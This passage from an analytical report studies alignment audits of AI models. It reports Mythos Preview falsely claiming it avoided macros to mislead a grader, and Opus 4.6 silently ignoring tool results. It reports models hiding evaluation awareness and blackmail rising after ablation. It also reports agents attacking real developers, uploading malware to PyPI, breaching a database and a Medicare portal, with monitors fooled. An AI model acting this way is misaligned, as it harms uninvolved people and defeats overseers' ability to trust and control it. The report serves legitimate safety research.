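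In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, found that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The user got the right number here, but a model that silently ignores surprising tool results could cause harm when the tool is right.

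The behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is harder to excuse. During training, it was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The researchers tested whether representations of a grader can affect behaviour in an artificial task. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that it described a penalty for even numbers, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than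 before, and more often than when a random vector was added. The experiment goes beyond reading the model's internal state because it changes that state and includes a control. However, Opus 4.6's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, so the result may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

The results of an NLA also depend on which layer it reads. An auditing agent with an NLA could work out that the model trained to please biased reward models was exploiting their known errors, without seeing any of the model's training data. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not reward models.

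*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to two other Opus 4.6 cases, one involving an invented software bug and the other an edited score file. Anyone who checks the code or the scores can discover this kind of misconduct without a lens. Internal readings help determine whether the model represented a statement as false while writing it, which would distinguish a fabrication from a mistake. Showing that this representation caused the fabrication would again require an ablation.

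### Unstated evaluation awareness

Audits are less informative if a model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a possible example when they gave Opus 4.6 a version of the blackmail scenario. The model declined to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it and did not mention a test in its reasoning, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

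To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each and had another model grade the NLA's descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should:

- **Tests compared with real use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts (4%), and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated any awareness.
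- **Steering.** Adding a direction for being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** The researchers rewrote an exam question about a chemical, for example, as a message from someone who had just made it. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences could be chance.

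These checks make it likely that the NLA detects a real representation related to testing, but each has a weakness. Exam questions have a recognisable format, so a description may refer to that format rather than to a suspicion of being tested. The steering test adds a direction for "test" to the state that the NLA then describes, so the NLA should mention a test whether or not the state works like a belief.

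The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the descriptions of 1% of a transcript's tokens mentioned a test, a sample of 50 tokens would flag the transcript about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a sample of 10 about 10% of the time. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, because the samples often missed the short passages where it did so.

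A later audit tried to connect Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested with its behaviour. An investigating model with interpretability tools read each transcript, and a judge scored how far that awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a judge can find a plausible link between an internal readout and a choice, but only an intervention can test whether the choice would have been different without that awareness.

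### Removing the signs of a test

Researchers tried such an intervention on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, where its J-lens readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". After they ablated the directions related to evaluation, the share of runs in which the model said it suspected a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 blackmail attempts falling in the edited runs would be less than 1 in 8,000, so the edit changed the model's behaviour. But the model still refrained from blackmail in 167 of the 180 edited runs (93%), so its good behaviour in this scenario didn't depend only on recognising the test.

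The rise in blackmail is more informative than the fall in stated awareness, because removing the direction for "fake" makes it harder for the model to write that word. The model may have held back before the edit because it represented the scenario as a test, or the edit may have disturbed its judgement in general, as deleting many active directions can. The count of 13 alone can't separate these explanations. A matched control would delete the same number of equally active J-lens directions unrelated to testing. If blackmail stayed at zero, the first explanation would be much stronger.

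Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, makes a related complaint about the audit of Mythos Preview. In the system card published with the model, Anthropic used emotion vectors, sparse autoencoder features and activation descriptions to study misbehaviour. But it did not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes that mattered most for safety. The published results therefore fit more than one account of what the emotion vectors represent, and applying both sets of tools to the same episodes could help to choose between these accounts.

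### The July 2026 cyber test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. UK AISI found agents acting beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

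In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target might use. It searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the code, created several fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. Throughout, it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

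The developer rejected the change, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In a statement quoted by The Record, the institute said that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

### Replaying the attack with different evidence

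In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run at the institute to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the developer for part of the simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was live. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue, with another model simulating the result of every command.

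With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that the model's actions depended much more on explicit limits than on facts about who would be hurt, though it is still alarming that the prohibition sometimes failed.

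A model could call an attack harmful and still carry it out for several reasons. The simplest is that being asked about harm makes the model use information it otherwise might not. It has to bring the evidence together to answer whether a person will be harmed, but not to disguise a piece of code. In the earlier toy equation, b affected the score only when the prompt included a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly note that follow-up questions let a model draw inferences it may not have drawn while acting. The written reasoning in the replays also fits this explanation, since only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

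Järviniemi and colleagues favour an additional explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often gave arguments that don't support its conclusion. In 90% of responses it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was simulated, though many human developers have such files in their projects. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the invalid arguments they found were for the developer being simulated, the conclusion that would permit the attack.

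That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew the developer was real and compiled the list of invalid arguments themselves. They would notice bad arguments for a false conclusion more readily than bad arguments for a true one. The comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that lets the model finish its task, and suggest that its safety training may work better for direct questions than for long tasks. They describe their evidence for causes in training as indirect, and neither hypothesis identifies an internal state.

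Like Mythos 5, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked just whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A second experiment used 100 invented cyber challenges, again with simulated tools, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

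| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

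The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that Anthropic could settle the question by ablating the evaluation-related directions in the newer models, with a matched control, and repeating the cyber challenges. If the attacks stayed rare, recognition of the test would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

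### An investigation with access to activations

The institute had the models' full written reasoning but relied on behaviour and text. Anthropic could also examine activations and training data when it investigated four similar incidents from its own testing. In these incidents, an outside partner had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

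Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One reason was an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw single tool results from the incident without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

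The activations only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. A search of the training data found no single root cause. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it on a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement in later models. The developer could not trace this behaviour to a particular state, even with the weights, the activations and the training data.

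A single run is poor evidence about a model's disposition, because chance can easily change the outcome. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped, but when Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. The pattern was clearer for Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was in scope. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

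### A breach with public consequences

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

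The political consequences went well beyond the technical ones, and the incident matters partly because of the three-month delay. These facts don't identify an internal cause. The agent might have represented the portal as a permitted target, represented it as forbidden and gone ahead anyway, or never represented whether it was permitted. Any of these could have led to the same breach. To tell them apart, investigators would need the original context and the model's activations, which only OpenAI can record.

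### Political prompts and insecure code

A model's internal state can affect people who never see the prompt if it changes the code the model writes. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive details irrelevant to the programming task changed the code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model. Without these details, the code had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%.

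CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning. The company suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had unintended side effects, much as narrow fine-tuning on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone.

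CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. A replication by a group with nothing to sell would carry more weight, and it is possible because R1's weights are open. Researchers could also use the weights to test the internal cause by finding a direction for politically sensitive subjects, ablating it while the model writes code, and comparing the result with ablating random directions. If the extra vulnerabilities disappeared only when the political direction was ablated, that direction would be a plausible cause. Without that test, the results show that a few words in the prompt changed the code, but not which internal states were involved.

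### From output to harm

Similar outputs had very different consequences in these cases. Mythos 5's malicious change to a developer's project reached a person who rejected it. Its malicious package on PyPI reached 15 systems that installed it. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. What the model generated was only one factor, and a rough formula separates it from the others:

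P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(review fails, given both)

An agent's access depends on its permissions and tools. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, and one without a network connection can't upload a package. If a model attempted an attack in 60% of runs, could always reach its target, and faced a reviewer who missed one attack in ten, harm would follow in 6% of runs. A network restriction that blocked 99% of attempts would reduce that to 0.06% without changing anything inside the model. This is why UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

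A reviewer may fail for the same reason as the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would not have flagged the PyPI incident, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A review is more useful when it doesn't depend on the model's own account. For code, passing the tests is not a safeguard either, as the list-adding shortcut showed.

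The same chain explains why investigators seldom identify an internal cause of an incident. By Lewis's test, the open internet connection was a cause of the PyPI incident, because without it the upload would have failed. So was the configuration error that left the connection open, and perhaps the prompt, which didn't specify which systems were in scope. Investigators can establish these causes from logs and can often correct them within days. To show that an internal state was also a cause, they would have to restore the exact context, remove the state, compare the result with a matched control, and repeat the run often enough to rule out chance. They would also have to do this in a simulation, which newer models can increasingly detect.
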